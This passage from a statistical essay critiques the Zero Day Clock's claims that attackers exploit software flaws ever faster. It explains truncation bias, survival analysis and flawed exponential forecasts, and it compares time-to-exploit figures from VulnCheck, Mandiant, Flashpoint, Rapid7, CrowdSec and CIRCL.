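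For some flaws from before 2022, however, the project uses exploit-code dates, which are often earlier than a catalogue listing would have been. This shortens some of the early waits and makes the fall less steep.

### What the two dates miss

Listing dates can still lag well behind the attacks. Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues (2026, *ThreatLens*) built a system that predicts which flaws CISA will list next. In their data from October 2021 to March 2026, the median time from publication to listing was 639 days. They warn against treating the listing date as the start of exploitation, since it also depends on how long reporting and cataloguing took.

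A shrinking delay in recording attacks makes attackers appear to speed up, whereas a constant delay would lengthen every measured time to exploit equally and create no trend. The delay has very probably shrunk, because catalogues have multiplied since 2021 and now draw on honeypots that report continuously. Nobody can tell by how much without independent dates for the attacks.

Late publication of NVD records has the reverse effect. It makes the measured wait too short, and a flaw that attackers exploited only after its announcement can count as a zero-day. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in their study of 6,464 Linux kernel flaws, *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*. They considered it unreliable to use dates from CVE records alone, because organisations sometimes assign identifiers retroactively and publish records after the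 fix, so they took their dates mainly from the kernel project's own files.

### Brian Martin's objections

Brian Martin, who writes as Jericho and works on the rival database VulnDB, raised several of these problems in March 2026, and most of his criticism concerns the early years. He says almost nobody tracked exploitation systematically in 2018. Makers of intrusion detection software had also long since stopped tying each attack signature to a single CVE number, because a general signature catches more variants. Analysts therefore had to go back over more than 15 years of recorded attacks and match them to particular flaws.

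Martin also objects to using CVE records as a source of disclosure dates. He writes that an identifier can come as much as ten years after disclosure, and CVE-1999-0145 covers a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983. Such delays could create a trend only if they had grown over time, and he gives no figures on that. But they can inflate the number of zero-days. For 2024, Martin found 320 on the Clock and 89 in VulnDB, which records the actual disclosure date separately. Some of that gap may also arise because the Clock counts same-day cases as zero-days.

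Martin concluded that the Clock's chart showed "more of a data skew than anything else", but conceded that he could hardly prove it without the project's raw data. Outsiders cannot easily check the 89 zero-days in his comparison either, because they come from VulnDB, a commercial product. Martin also could not explain why VulnDB had slightly fewer exploited flaws than the Clock for 2025 and 2026, when it held 6,810 in all, against 4,621 in VulnCheck's catalogue.

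He also wrongly dates the start of CISA's catalogue to October 2022. It followed a government directive of November 2021, as runZero's *KEVology* confirms. The mistake adds eleven months to the period without CISA data, but his point about 2018 holds with either date.

Zero Day Clock has acknowledged part of the problem. In February 2026, it listed four limitations, including observation bias, since it uses only public evidence and secret attacks may have come earlier. By June, it had added right-censoring to the list and warned on that basis that the recent values are too low. It attributes this bias to undetected exploitation and does not mention attacks that have yet to happen, which probably account for more of the bias among flaws disclosed only a few months ago.

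Readers could easily miss these warnings, which were at the bottom of the signatories page, below more than a hundred quotations. The project also did not adjust for the bias it described, and kept listing the 2026 average in the same column as the 2018 average.

### The curve that reaches zero

The Clock's site also had a survival curve for each year, showing what share of the flaws remained unexploited at each age. Tom's Hardware read the 2026 curve as showing that 0% of flaws remain unexploited after six weeks, compared with about 24% for 2025.

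The curve cannot show this, because it includes only flaws that attackers have exploited. Every such curve must reach zero at the longest wait in the data. The 2026 curve had to reach zero within 130 days, even if attackers were going to exploit hundreds more of the year's flaws that summer. The six weeks are the longest wait that anyone had recorded by May.

Most published flaws were not in the curve. The NVD had published 30,624 flaws in 2026 by 5 June, according to Aviatrix, and the Clock's May audit included 44 exploited ones. The dates differ by a few weeks, but roughly one flaw in 700 had a confirmed attack. A survival curve for all published flaws would have stayed above 99%.

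According to the article, the curves also start lower than they used to, at about 25% for 2026 compared with 60 to 70% for 2021. The constant-speed illustration produces the same pattern. On the day of publication, 77% of its visible flaws from 2021 are still unexploited, compared with 20% of those from 2026. After six weeks, 44% of the 2025 flaws and 7% of the 2026 flaws are still unexploited. In a cohort of 44, that 7% is three flaws, while the Clock had none, so the real curve is slightly steeper than truncation alone would make it.

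### Forty-four flaws

Chance matters more for 2026 than for any other year in the table. A single 60-day wait moves that year's mean by about a day and a half. If the 44 flaws were a random sample, 30 zero-days among them would be consistent with a true share between about 53% and 80% (a 95% confidence interval), a range that just includes 2025's share of 54%. But the 44 are the flaws that attackers exploited first and that catalogue staff confirmed soonest, so they are not a random sample.

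### Giving every year the same time

The simplest remedy is to count only attacks that occur within a fixed period after each flaw is published, say 90 days. Flaws published less than 90 days ago are left out until they reach that age. In the illustration, a limit of 65 days gives every year from 2018 to 2026 the same trimmed mean of 4 days and the same zero-day share of 80%. The apparent acceleration disappears, as it should, because the illustration assumes that attackers have not changed.

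Zero Day Clock had adopted this method by September 2026 for its chart of severity scores. The chart shows that 270 of every 10,000 flaws rated critical were attacked within 90 days, compared with 92 of every 10,000 rated high. It marks 2026 as 44% observable, apparently because only 44% of the year was at least 90 days in the past. Applying the same method to time to exploit would show whether the share of flaws attacked within a week or a month has really grown.

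Equal follow-up does not correct inaccurate exploitation dates. If attackers exploited a flaw in 2018 but CISA didn't list it until November 2021, the listing falls far outside the 90 days and the case drops out of the count. Cohorts from before the catalogues would then appear to have had far fewer early attacks than later cohorts. A fair comparison also needs to start in a year when the catalogues were recording attacks as they happened, probably 2022 or 2023.

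### Keeping the unexploited flaws

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, makes use of all the flaws, including those that nobody has attacked. The usual tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each age it takes the flaws that are still unexploited and old enough to observe, and works out what fraction of them attackers exploit at that age. It then multiplies together the fractions that escape:

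*share still unexploited at age t = product of (1 − d/n) over all ages up to t*

Here d is the number of flaws exploited at a given age and n is the number still under observation. If attackers exploit five of 1,000 published flaws on the day of publication, the share still unexploited is 99.5%. Another 200 of the 1,000 are less than 30 days old, so they leave the count before day 30. Attackers exploit one of the remaining 795 on day 30, so the share falls to 99.5% × (1 − 1/795), or about 99.4%. The calculation includes the 200 young flaws for as long as they could be observed, without guessing what will happen to them later.

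Przymus and colleagues have already used the method to estimate how long flaws in the Linux kernel went without a fix, and they note that Householder and colleagues used it in 2020 to estimate how long exploit code took to be published. For attacks, the method gives no median time to exploit, because attackers exploit only about 1.5% of flaws and the curve never comes near 50%. It can instead give a probability, such as the chance of an attack within 30 days. A probability makes a less striking headline but is more useful to a company deciding what to patch.

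When only the exploited flaws are available, analysts can count backwards instead, a method that Seaman and colleagues describe. For each length of wait, it asks what fraction of the waits of that length or less had exactly that length, and it uses only flaws old enough to have shown it. Suppose that 30 of the flaws from each month will eventually be exploited, ten in the month of publication, ten a month later and ten two months later. An analyst looks at the data at the end of March:

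| Published in | Wait of 0 months | Wait of 1 month | Wait of 2 months | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 month |
| February | 10 | 10 | not yet visible | 0.5 months |
| March | 10 | not yet visible | not yet visible | 0 months |

The averages fall to zero in two months, even though attackers are no faster. The analyst can correct for this by counting backwards from the longest wait, two months. Only January's flaws were old enough to show a two-month wait, and 10 of those 30 did, so two thirds of all waits are shorter than two months. Flaws from both January and February were old enough to show a one-month wait. Of their 40 waits of one month or less, 20 lasted one month, so the two thirds splits evenly between waits of one month and waits of zero. The method therefore recovers the true pattern, in which waits of zero, one and two months each make up a third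 of the total.

It does so by assuming that the pattern is the same for each month. To test whether attackers have become faster, an analyst has to let the pattern vary between cohorts, and the comparison can then extend only as far as the data on the youngest cohort. In May 2026, those data covered waits of up to 130 days. They contained no information about what proportion of waits would be longer, as Seaman and colleagues show for the general case. The average time to exploit for 2026's flaws was therefore unknown, and no correction could have supplied it. The analyst could only compare the pattern within the first 130 days with the same period in earlier years.

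### Grouping by the year of listing

Several publishers avoid the problem of young cohorts by grouping flaws by the year a catalogue listed them, as the Clock's September counts do, so that old flaws are included with their full waits. CISA's data show no acceleration when grouped this way. Aviatrix found median waits of 15 days for flaws listed in 2023, 35 for 2024, 30 for 2025 and 44 for the first five months of 2026. *The KEV gap* (2026), from the security company Barracuda, left out flaws published before 2022 and found medians of 6, 9, 12 and 14 days for the same four years.

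These figures do not show that attackers have slowed down, because they measure CISA's listings and this grouping also distorts the median. When the number of published flaws is growing, each year's listings contain disproportionately many recent flaws with short waits, which pushes the median down. Barracuda's cut-off pushes it up, because a flaw listed in 2023 could have waited at most two years, while one listed in mid-2026 could have waited more than four.

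## Can the trend be extended to one hour and one minute?

In May 2026 the Zero Day Clock forecast that the average time to exploit would fall to one hour in 2027 and eventually to one minute. The project's figures do not support this. The only formula it has described, when fitted to the May table, predicts a time to exploit of one hour in the 2030s. Most of the dates behind the Clock are also too coarse to measure an interval of one hour.

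### The forecasts and the model

The forecast dates have moved several times. An early version of the site, described by Resilient Cyber, showed the time to exploit falling below one day and one hour during 2026 and reaching one minute in 2028. Martin saw the 2028 date in March and doubted it because he thought the early years were so skewed. By May, according to Tom's Hardware, the one-hour date had moved to 2027 and one minute no longer had a date. In September, the investment firm a16z put one minute in 2027, according to *1 minute*, a blog post by the security company Strike. Strike warned that the figure was disputed and that the Clock had since revised its method.

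Zero Day Clock described the model behind its forecast in February 2026:

*TTE(year) = a · e^(−b(year − 2018))*

TTE is the time to exploit, *a* is the curve's value for 2018, and *b* sets how fast the curve falls. Because *b* is constant, TTE shrinks by the same percentage every year. The project chose *a* and *b* by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the yearly medians.

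It did not publish the two values. Neither the May reproducibility guide nor the June method description gives a newer formula. The May audit records only that the model's R², a measure of fit, was at least 0.98 and that the forecast dates matched the model's output.

The forecast dates seem to follow a different average from the one in the formula. Resilient Cyber's list has the wait falling below a year around 2021, below a month around 2025 and below a week in 2026. The trimmed means crossed those thresholds at those times, at 304, 21 and 2.4 days. The median was already below a year for the flaws of 2020 and below a week for those of 2023. It was zero for 2025, so it makes no sense to forecast that it will reach one hour in 2027. The forecast must be about the mean, and the project has never described a model for the mean.

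### Fitting the curve to the May table

The May table has enough data to refit the curve. With *a* = 780 and *b* = 0.55, the formula fits the medians with an R² of 0.98, as the audit requires. But it gives 9.6 days for 2026, where the table has zero, and 5.5 days for 2027. The least-squares fit is somewhat steeper and comes a little closer to the forecast, but it doesn't reach one hour until 2034. The next table shows both curves and two for the trimmed means.

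| Curve | *b* | R² | Value for 2026 | One hour | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, *a* = 780 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 9.6 days | 2036 | 2043 |
| Medians, least squares (*a* = 795) | 0.63 | 0.99 | 5.1 days | 2034 | 2040 |
| Means, least squares (*a* = 860) | 0.35 | 0.98 | 52 days | 2046 | 2058 |
| Means, drawn through 2018 and 2026 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 2.4 days | 2031–32 | 2037 |

The last curve, which is the most favourable to the forecast, falls from the 2018 mean of 830 days to the 2026 mean of 2.4 days, halving about every 11 months. At that rate, going from 2.4 days to one hour would take almost six halvings, or about five and a half years. To reach one hour in 2027, the mean would have to fall to less than a fiftieth of its 2026 value in a single year.

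A high R² says very little about any of these dates. The formula is:

*R² = 1 − (sum of squared misses) / (sum of squared distances from the average)*

For the medians, the second sum is about 597,500, and flaws from 2018 and 2019 account for 74% of it. A curve that roughly fits those two years will therefore have a high R² even if it fits the later years poorly. The first curve in the table misses the 2026 median by 9.6 days, but the squared error is only 92, which lowers R² by less than 0.0002. An error of 9.6 days is 230 hours, which is far too large for a forecast about one hour.

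Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the medians gives the recent years more weight, because an error by a factor of two then counts the same at 800 days as at eight hours. This line reaches one hour in 2027 and one minute around 2031. But the medians for 2025 and 2026 are zero, which has no logarithm, so the fit has to leave out the two years closest to the forecast. R² drops to about 0.90, and the line puts the 2018 median at about 1,660 days, more than twice the real figure.

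The means don't follow an exponential curve closely either. They fell by 26% from 2018 flaws to 2019 flaws, and by 89% from 2025 flaws to 2026 flaws. Right truncation exaggerates the last drop, because the 2026 flaws were at most four months old. Even if the mean fell by 89% again, it would be 6.6 hours for 2027 flaws.

VulnCheck's data would put the dates at least a decade later. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the median wait in VulnCheck's count was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 a year earlier. If it kept falling by a third each year, it would reach one hour in about 2045, but two readings are a poor basis for a forecast. *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had also found the timing of exploitation in 2025 highly consistent with 2024.

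### Below zero

An exponential curve of this kind approaches zero but never reaches it, yet the Clock's mean fell below zero within weeks of the May headline. *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (Geenens, 2026) reports a mean of −8 hours on 23 July. In August it was −23 hours.

Unless the project changed its data in the meantime, the average fell below both one hour and one minute long before the forecast dates. This does not show how often attackers strike an hour or a minute after publication. Negative and positive waits cancel out, so the average can be any small number even when hardly any single wait is close to it.

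Gerlach argues that the mean for 2026 will stay negative as more of the year's cases come in, because incomplete data can pull a mean towards zero but not below it. This is wrong, because every 2026 flaw that attackers first exploit in 2027 or 2028 will add a long positive wait. Suppose attackers exploit ten of a year's flaws ten days early and another ten 100 days late. The mean is −10 days while only the first ten are visible, and 45 days once all twenty are.

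### Dates without hours

Most of the Clock's exploitation dates give only the day, so it usually records a wait of zero whether an attack comes one minute after publication or 12 hours later on the same day. If the NVD publishes a flaw at 11:59 p.m., the Clock records a wait of one minute for an attack at any time the next day, because it counts only to midnight.

Averaging waits recorded in whole days can't show how many hours attackers took. If 23 flaws have a wait of zero and one has a wait of 24 hours, the ordinary mean is one hour, although nobody attacked any of them an hour after publication. To observe waits of an hour, the project would need the time of each first attack as well as the day. Some honeypots could supply this, but only for the flaws they can detect.

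A median of zero cannot fall to one hour or one minute, because both are above zero. Under the February rules, the project set all negative waits to zero before taking the median, so a median of zero could not fall any further. The Zero Day Clock text from June no longer mentions that step for medians. Without it, the median could become negative if attackers exploited more than half of a year's flaws before the day of publication.

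### The case for very short gaps

The speed at which AI tools can now produce exploits is a better argument for the forecast than the curve is. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* reports that in an experiment by Anthropic, one of its Claude models had a first working exploit within an hour of a Firefox patch becoming public. Attackers may not even need the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit before the fix was public, working from only a rough idea of the flaw.

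Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has changed its rules partly for this reason. It now treats a gap of zero between patch and exploitation as "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The team used to wait up to 30 days after a fix before publishing the details, so that users had time to update, but it dropped that delay because the patch already shows attackers where the flaw is. Project Zero assumed the zero gap to set policy and did not measure it from real attacks, but the assumption shows that experienced researchers take very short gaps seriously.

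Martin, the Clock's sharpest critic, also accepts part of this argument. He calls exploit writing by language models the wildcard in any forecast, because some of the most powerful exploits used to take people weeks to write.

Still, an exploit is only one part of an attack. Anthropic points out that attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Clock's own essay, *The Collapse*, allows less than an hour for creating an exploit but up to 24 hours before attacks begin.

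The time from disclosure to attack can be much longer than the time it takes to write an exploit. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an August 2026 campaign in which an operator set a few hundred AI agents on a print-management program. The agents went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in less than four hours, but they used two flaws that had been public for four days, so the time from disclosure to attack was about four days. Faster exploit writing could have saved at most a few hours of that. For the average to reach one minute through attacks after publication, attackers would have to be ready and waiting for nearly every flaw they exploit, including those in obscure products.

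### A forecast that could be checked

A better forecast would predict the share of new flaws that attackers exploit within a fixed number of days. Flaws from every year would then be tracked for the same length of time, and negative waits could not cancel out positive ones. If the window were a week or more, dates without a time of day would be precise enough.

The September severity chart from Zero Day Clock already gives such a share. For flaws published in 2026, it shows attacks within 90 days on 3.98% of those rated critical (above the rate for all years) and 0.74% of those rated high (below it). A company whose software typically has 50 critical flaws a year could expect attacks on about two of them within 90 days. The 2026 figures are provisional because fewer than half of the year's flaws could be followed for 90 days.

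The share has its own weakness because it also depends on how many flaws are published. That number rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security. If most of the additional flaws don't interest attackers, the share can fall even when the number of attacks rises.

Comparing a short window with a long one avoids this. Suppose attackers exploit 90 of a year's flaws within 90 days, 30 of them in the first week. If the next year's numbers are 120 and 60, attacks have become more common, and the proportion in the first week has risen from a third to a half. Calculating that proportion doesn't require the number of published flaws. A forecaster could predict this proportion for the flaws of 2027, and by April 2028 anyone with the catalogues could calculate a first answer.

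## What do other measurements of the same gap show?

Publishers' latest averages for the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first attack range from minus seven days to 298 days. Most of the spread exists because the publishers count different flaws and measure between different events. Nearly all the averages have fallen over time. But VulnCheck, whose catalogue supplies most of the Zero Day Clock's dates, found that attackers exploited about as many flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026 as in 2024 and 2025.

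Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports the figure from Google, whose subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins. Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, gives a yearly series in *N-Day Vulnerability Trends*. Rapid7 (2026) timed how long serious flaws took to reach CISA's catalogue, and Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, gives Rapid7's results for the third quarter of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers flaws added to its catalogue between January and June. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) uses attack reports from servers that run the company's free security software. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, at the Luxembourg response centre CIRCL, combined several catalogues with other public evidence.

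| Measurement | Wait starts | Wait ends | Flaws counted | Grouped by | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher (Google) | Patch release | First known exploitation | Flaws Google tracked as exploited | Year of disclosure, at least for 2023 | Mean | −7 days for 2025 |
| Flashpoint | Disclosure | First observed exploitation | Flaws in its own KEV catalogue | Year (of which event, not stated) | Mean | 745 days for 2020, 44 for 2025 |
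| Rapid7, yearly | Publication | CISA listing | High- and critical-severity flaws | Year | Median | 8.5 days for 2024, 5.0 for 2025 |
| Rapid7, third quarter, in Pogorelec | Public disclosure | Exploitation | 43 newly exploited high- and critical-severity flaws | Quarter | "Average" | 3 days |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | 884 flaws in 2025, 495 in the first half of 2026 | When exploitation was first seen | Median | 120 days, then 80 |
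| CrowdSec | CVE publication | First attack on its users' servers | 332 flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 | All together | None given | 36% within a day |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Earliest dated disclosure | Earliest evidence, mostly catalogue listings | 2,389 flaws with evidence after disclosure | All together | Median | 298 days |

### Google's minus seven days

Google measures the wait from the vendor's release of a patch, so the wait is negative if attackers used the flaw earlier. Google's average wait has fallen in every study. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* gives 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 44 for 2020 and early 2021, and 32 for 2021 and 2022. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an average of five days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds −1 day for 2024 and −7 for 2025. (The 22 seconds are the time one criminal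 group takes to pass access to another.) Most of the decline, from 63 days to five, had happened by 2023.

An average like this can fall because attackers exploit patched flaws sooner, or because zero-days make up more of the total. The Mandiant researchers Casey Charrier and Jared Semrau, whom Duo quotes, ruled out the second cause for the drop from 44 days to 32, since the proportion of zero-days had barely changed, from 61% to 62%. By 2023 the proportion had risen to 70%. Mandiant tracked 138 exploited flaws disclosed that year and classed 97 of them as zero-days, according to matthewnichols (2024), in *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on Google's security forum. If zero-day attacks came ten days before the patch on average and other attacks 60 days after it, a rise in the zero-day share from 62% to 70% would lower the mean from about 17 days to 11 without any attacker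 becoming faster.

The mean of −7 days doesn't by itself show that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released", as Kutscher infers. The mean would also be −7 days if attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it. The 70% zero-day share is better evidence for Kutscher's claim, at least for 2023.

Google's sample also leans towards zero-days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) bases its metrics on investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Help Net Security reports that the three flaws Mandiant saw exploited most often that year were all zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least two groups exploited the Microsoft flaw, in SharePoint, before the patch, and three more did so after it. Investigators hired by large organisations after a break-in will see many such cases and few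 attacks on obscure website plugins.

This series is fairer than the Clock's in one respect. Mandiant published its 2023 average in October 2024 and its 2025 average in 2026, so it had not watched the older flaws for years longer than the newer ones. If it kept a similar schedule for the earlier studies, right truncation shortened all of the averages by similar amounts and can't explain most of the decline. The 2025 figure may still rise, since some of that year's flaws will first be attacked much later. Charrier and a colleague also warned, according to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's summary, that publishers seldom give the date of a first attack and sometimes give only the month or quarter. The average of −7 days is therefore more exact than the underlying dates seem to justify.

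### Flashpoint's fall from 745 days to 44

Flashpoint's base year is 2020, the first year in the company's own table and the year given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate*. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* (2026) incorrectly gives 2018. Flashpoint publishes VulnDB, the database that Brian Martin, a critic of the Clock, works on. So a rival data source shows a decline about as steep as the Clock's.

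It may be steep for the same reason. Flashpoint does not state whether a year in its table is the year of disclosure or of exploitation. If it is the year of disclosure and the data end with 2025, a flaw disclosed in mid-2020 had 2,009 days in which to be attacked, and one disclosed in mid-2025 had 183:

| Year | Mean time to exploit (days) | Days from mid-year to the end of 2025 | Mean as a share of those days |
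|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 745 | 2,009 | 37% |
| 2021 | 518 | 1,644 | 32% |
| 2022 | 405 | 1,279 | 32% |
| 2023 | 296 | 914 | 32% |
| 2024 | 115 | 548 | 21% |
| 2025 | 44 | 183 | 24% |

The mean fell by 94%, and the time available fell by 91%. The remaining difference could arise without attackers getting faster. Flashpoint classes over 80% of the exploited flaws it tracked in the past four years as n-days. Suppose attackers always exploit 20% of flaws at disclosure and the other 80% at an even rate over the next five and a half years. An analyst at the end of 2025 would find a mean of 804 days for flaws from 2020 and 24 days for flaws from 2025, a steeper fall than Flashpoint reported.

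If Flashpoint instead groups flaws by the year of exploitation, truncation does not explain the result. The result would then depend on how many old flaws its analysts recorded each year, and the company's post does not give those numbers.

### Rapid7's five days and three days

Rapid7 measures the time to a CISA listing, so its result reflects CISA's speed as well as the attackers'. Its median for high- and critical-severity flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 between 2024 and 2025, and its mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5. Over the same two years, Aviatrix's median for the whole catalogue fell by only a seventh, while Barracuda's median, which excludes flaws published before 2022, rose.

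The choice of flaws probably accounts for the difference. Rapid7's *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026) describes its exploited flaws as newly disclosed, with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10. Counting only new flaws excludes those first exploited long after disclosure. Rapid7 counted 146 such flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024 and seven in 2022. Seven is implausibly low for a full count, since the Clock's table has 450 exploited flaws with 2022 identifiers. Some of the increase must therefore come from better records or a change in what Rapid7 counted.

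Rapid7 announced an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation for the third quarter of 2026, and Pogorelec adds that 71% of the exploitation came within the first week. If the average is a mean, the other 29%, which took at least eight days, contribute at least 2.3 days to it. The average for the first 71% would then be less than a day. The figures fit together more easily if Rapid7 used a median, or if some flaws were exploited before disclosure. Quick attacks were also likely in this sample because 34 of the 43 flaws needed neither a login nor any action by a user, which makes them easy to attack automatically.

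### VulnCheck: the Clock's main source, grouped differently

VulnCheck took every flaw that entered its catalogue in a given period and measured from the publication of the CVE record to the earliest evidence of exploitation. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Over the same time the share exploited on or before publication day also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%, so one headline figure suggests that attackers sped up and the other suggests that they slowed down. The full distribution helps to explain this:

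| Wait from CVE publication to first evidence | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or exploited before publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| All flaws | 884 | 495 |

The share of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication barely rose, from 38.0% in 2025 to 38.6% in 2026. Within that group, a smaller share was exploited on publication day and a larger share in the weeks after. Flaws exploited more than a year after publication fell from 36% of the total to 30%.

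The smaller share of flaws that waited more than a year is enough to account for the lower median. In 2025, the middle flaw of the 884 was about the 106th of the 228 in the 32–365-day group, or 47% of the way through it. Removing 79 of the flaws that waited more than a year would lower their share to 2026's 30% and make the middle flaw the 67th in the group, 29% of the way through. In the actual 2026 data, it was 37% of the way through. If waits within the group are spread similarly in both periods, the median would have fallen even with no change in how quickly attackers reached newer flaws. Among flaws exploited within a year of publication, the share exploited in the first 31 days fell from 60% in 2025 to 55% in 2026.

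#### Why the grouping matters

The Clock groups flaws by the year in their CVE identifier. Its zero-day share rose from 54% for 2025 to 68% for 2026, while VulnCheck's fell. The Clock's table implies about 261 zero-days for 2025, close to VulnCheck's count of 256. Their 2025 shares differ because the Clock divides by the 483 exploited flaws with a 2025 identifier, while VulnCheck divides by all 884 flaws it first saw exploited in 2025, many of them years old.

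The counts for 2026 differ widely. The Clock's May table had 44 exploited flaws with 2026 identifiers, 30 of them zero-days, whereas VulnCheck recorded 116 flaws exploited on or before the day they were published in the half-year. The Clock's earlier cut-off and flaws with 2025 identifiers explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The Clock's row for 2026 may have been missing flaws that its own sources listed.

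Grouping flaws by the date of exploitation avoids truncation because every wait in the group has already ended, but the result depends on how many flaws of each age exist. Suppose attackers exploit ten of each year's flaws in the year of publication and ten more the year after. Each year's group then contains ten short waits and ten long ones. Now suppose the number of published flaws doubles, and attackers exploit the same proportion as before. In the first year of the doubling, there are 20 short waits from the new flaws and ten long ones from the previous year's, so the share of short waits rises from half to two thirds even though attackers are no faster. The next year there are 20 of each, and the share returns to half.

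Something like this may have happened in 2026. The number of CVE records published in the first half was 45% higher than in the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose 10%. A surge of new flaws should shorten the median for a while.

The increase in new flaws also affects how to interpret the most suggestive change in VulnCheck's data, the growth of the 1–31-day group. That group had 80 cases in 2025, an average of 40 per half-year, and 75 in the first half of 2026, a difference too large to put down to chance. But with roughly 45% more new flaws to choose from, attackers with unchanged habits would have produced about 58 cases, and the difference between 58 and 75 could be chance.

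#### Equal time for each cohort

*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) also groups exploited flaws into half-year cohorts by publication date and marks where recent cohorts are still incomplete. Cohorts can therefore be compared over the same 31 days, which the Clock's yearly averages do not allow. About 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 reached the catalogue within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The 2024 and 2025 figures almost certainly cover half-years too, because VulnCheck's other table has 336 such cases for the whole of 2025.

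The number of early attacks stayed flat while the number of published flaws rose sharply, so any one new flaw was less likely to be attacked within a month. Garrity, one of the Clock's signatories, describes early exploitation as "holding steady rather than accelerating". The 2026 number may still grow a little as late evidence comes in. The comparison also groups together all attacks within 31 days, so it would not show a shift from three weeks to three days.

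Changes in who watches for attacks affect all of these figures. In the first half of 2026, 79 sources were each the first to report at least one exploited flaw. Patchstack, which works on WordPress plugin security, was first for 70 of the 495 flaws, CrowdSec for 64, and CISA for 19. Garrity links the increase in exploited flaws since 2024 to WordPress security companies, which began issuing many more CVE identifiers for plugins. Content management systems such as WordPress accounted for a third of the flaws in the 2026 data, a larger share than in the past. When a catalogue adds sources like these, it adds new flaws that someone was already monitoring for exploitation.

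CrowdSec's own data show how much this kind of monitoring affects the result. Of the 332 flaws it tracked, attackers targeted 36% within a day of publication, 63% within a week and 85% within 30 days. The 30-day figure is more than twice VulnCheck's. When a new flaw appears, CrowdSec sends its users a filter, or "virtual patch", and their servers then report attempts to exploit the flaw. This method is very good at detecting the first attempts on new flaws but much less useful for a flaw from 2015. The reported attempts also did not necessarily succeed.

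### CIRCL's 298 days

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined the 3,758 flaws for which their database held evidence of exploitation as of early November 2026. For each flaw, they used the date of the earliest dated public record as the disclosure date and the date of the earliest dated evidence as the exploitation date. They excluded exploitation dates that fell on days when a catalogue listed or imported a large batch. With those dates excluded, 2,389 flaws had exploitation evidence dated after disclosure, and the median gap was 298 days. A quarter of these gaps were shorter than 28 days, and a quarter were longer than 1,316 days, or about three and a half years.

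Evidence came before disclosure for 69 flaws, by a median of 4.3 days. The study counts a flaw as neither early nor late when both dates fall on the same day and one lacks a time of day. Based on the study's totals, roughly 190 to 260 flaws may fall into this group. Even if the Clock's rule counted all of them as zero-days, the zero-day share would be only 10% to 12%.

The median is high mainly because of how the study dates exploitation. Nearly two thirds of its exploitation dates are catalogue listings, which normally come after the attack, so the true median is shorter, though nobody can tell by how much. The researchers could establish whether the patch or the evidence of exploitation came first for 366 flaws. The patch came first for 307 of them, by a median of 188 days. The researchers caution that this mostly reflects late listings of flaws that vendors had patched long before, and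 does not show that the first attack came after the patch.

Errors in the source data changed these results more than any choice of formula. The first run counted Exploit-DB entries as attacks because the classification scheme had no category for a proof of concept. Fixing this reduced the number of flaws with exploitation evidence from 5,620 to 3,574.

They found another error in a catalogue called Previdian, where 375 of 3,302 entries had the CVE record's publication time, copied to the second, instead of a listing date. With those entries included, 157 flaws instead of 69 would have appeared to be exploited before disclosure, most of them by a fraction of a second. The Clock counts a wait of zero as a zero-day, so similar placeholders in its sources would inflate its share of zero-days. There is no evidence that its sources contain any, but the Clock's audit did not check for them.

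The CIRCL study is useful for judging the quality of the dates. It pools flaws of all ages and gives no yearly figures, so it can't show whether exploitation has sped up.

### From minus seven days to 298, step by step

A hypothetical set of eleven flaws can produce both ends of the range. For simplicity, each flaw's patch, announcement and CVE record all appear on the same day. Counting from that day, attackers first exploit five of the flaws at −45, −15, −4, 5 and 24 days (negative numbers mean before it), and the other six at 240, 400, 700, 1,100, 1,500 and 2,000 days.

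1. An incident-response company investigates attacks on the first five flaws only. Their mean wait is −7 days.
2. A colleague prefers the median of the same five, which is −4 days.
3. A catalogue covers all eleven flaws and has the true date of each first attack. The median is now 240 days, and the mean is 537.
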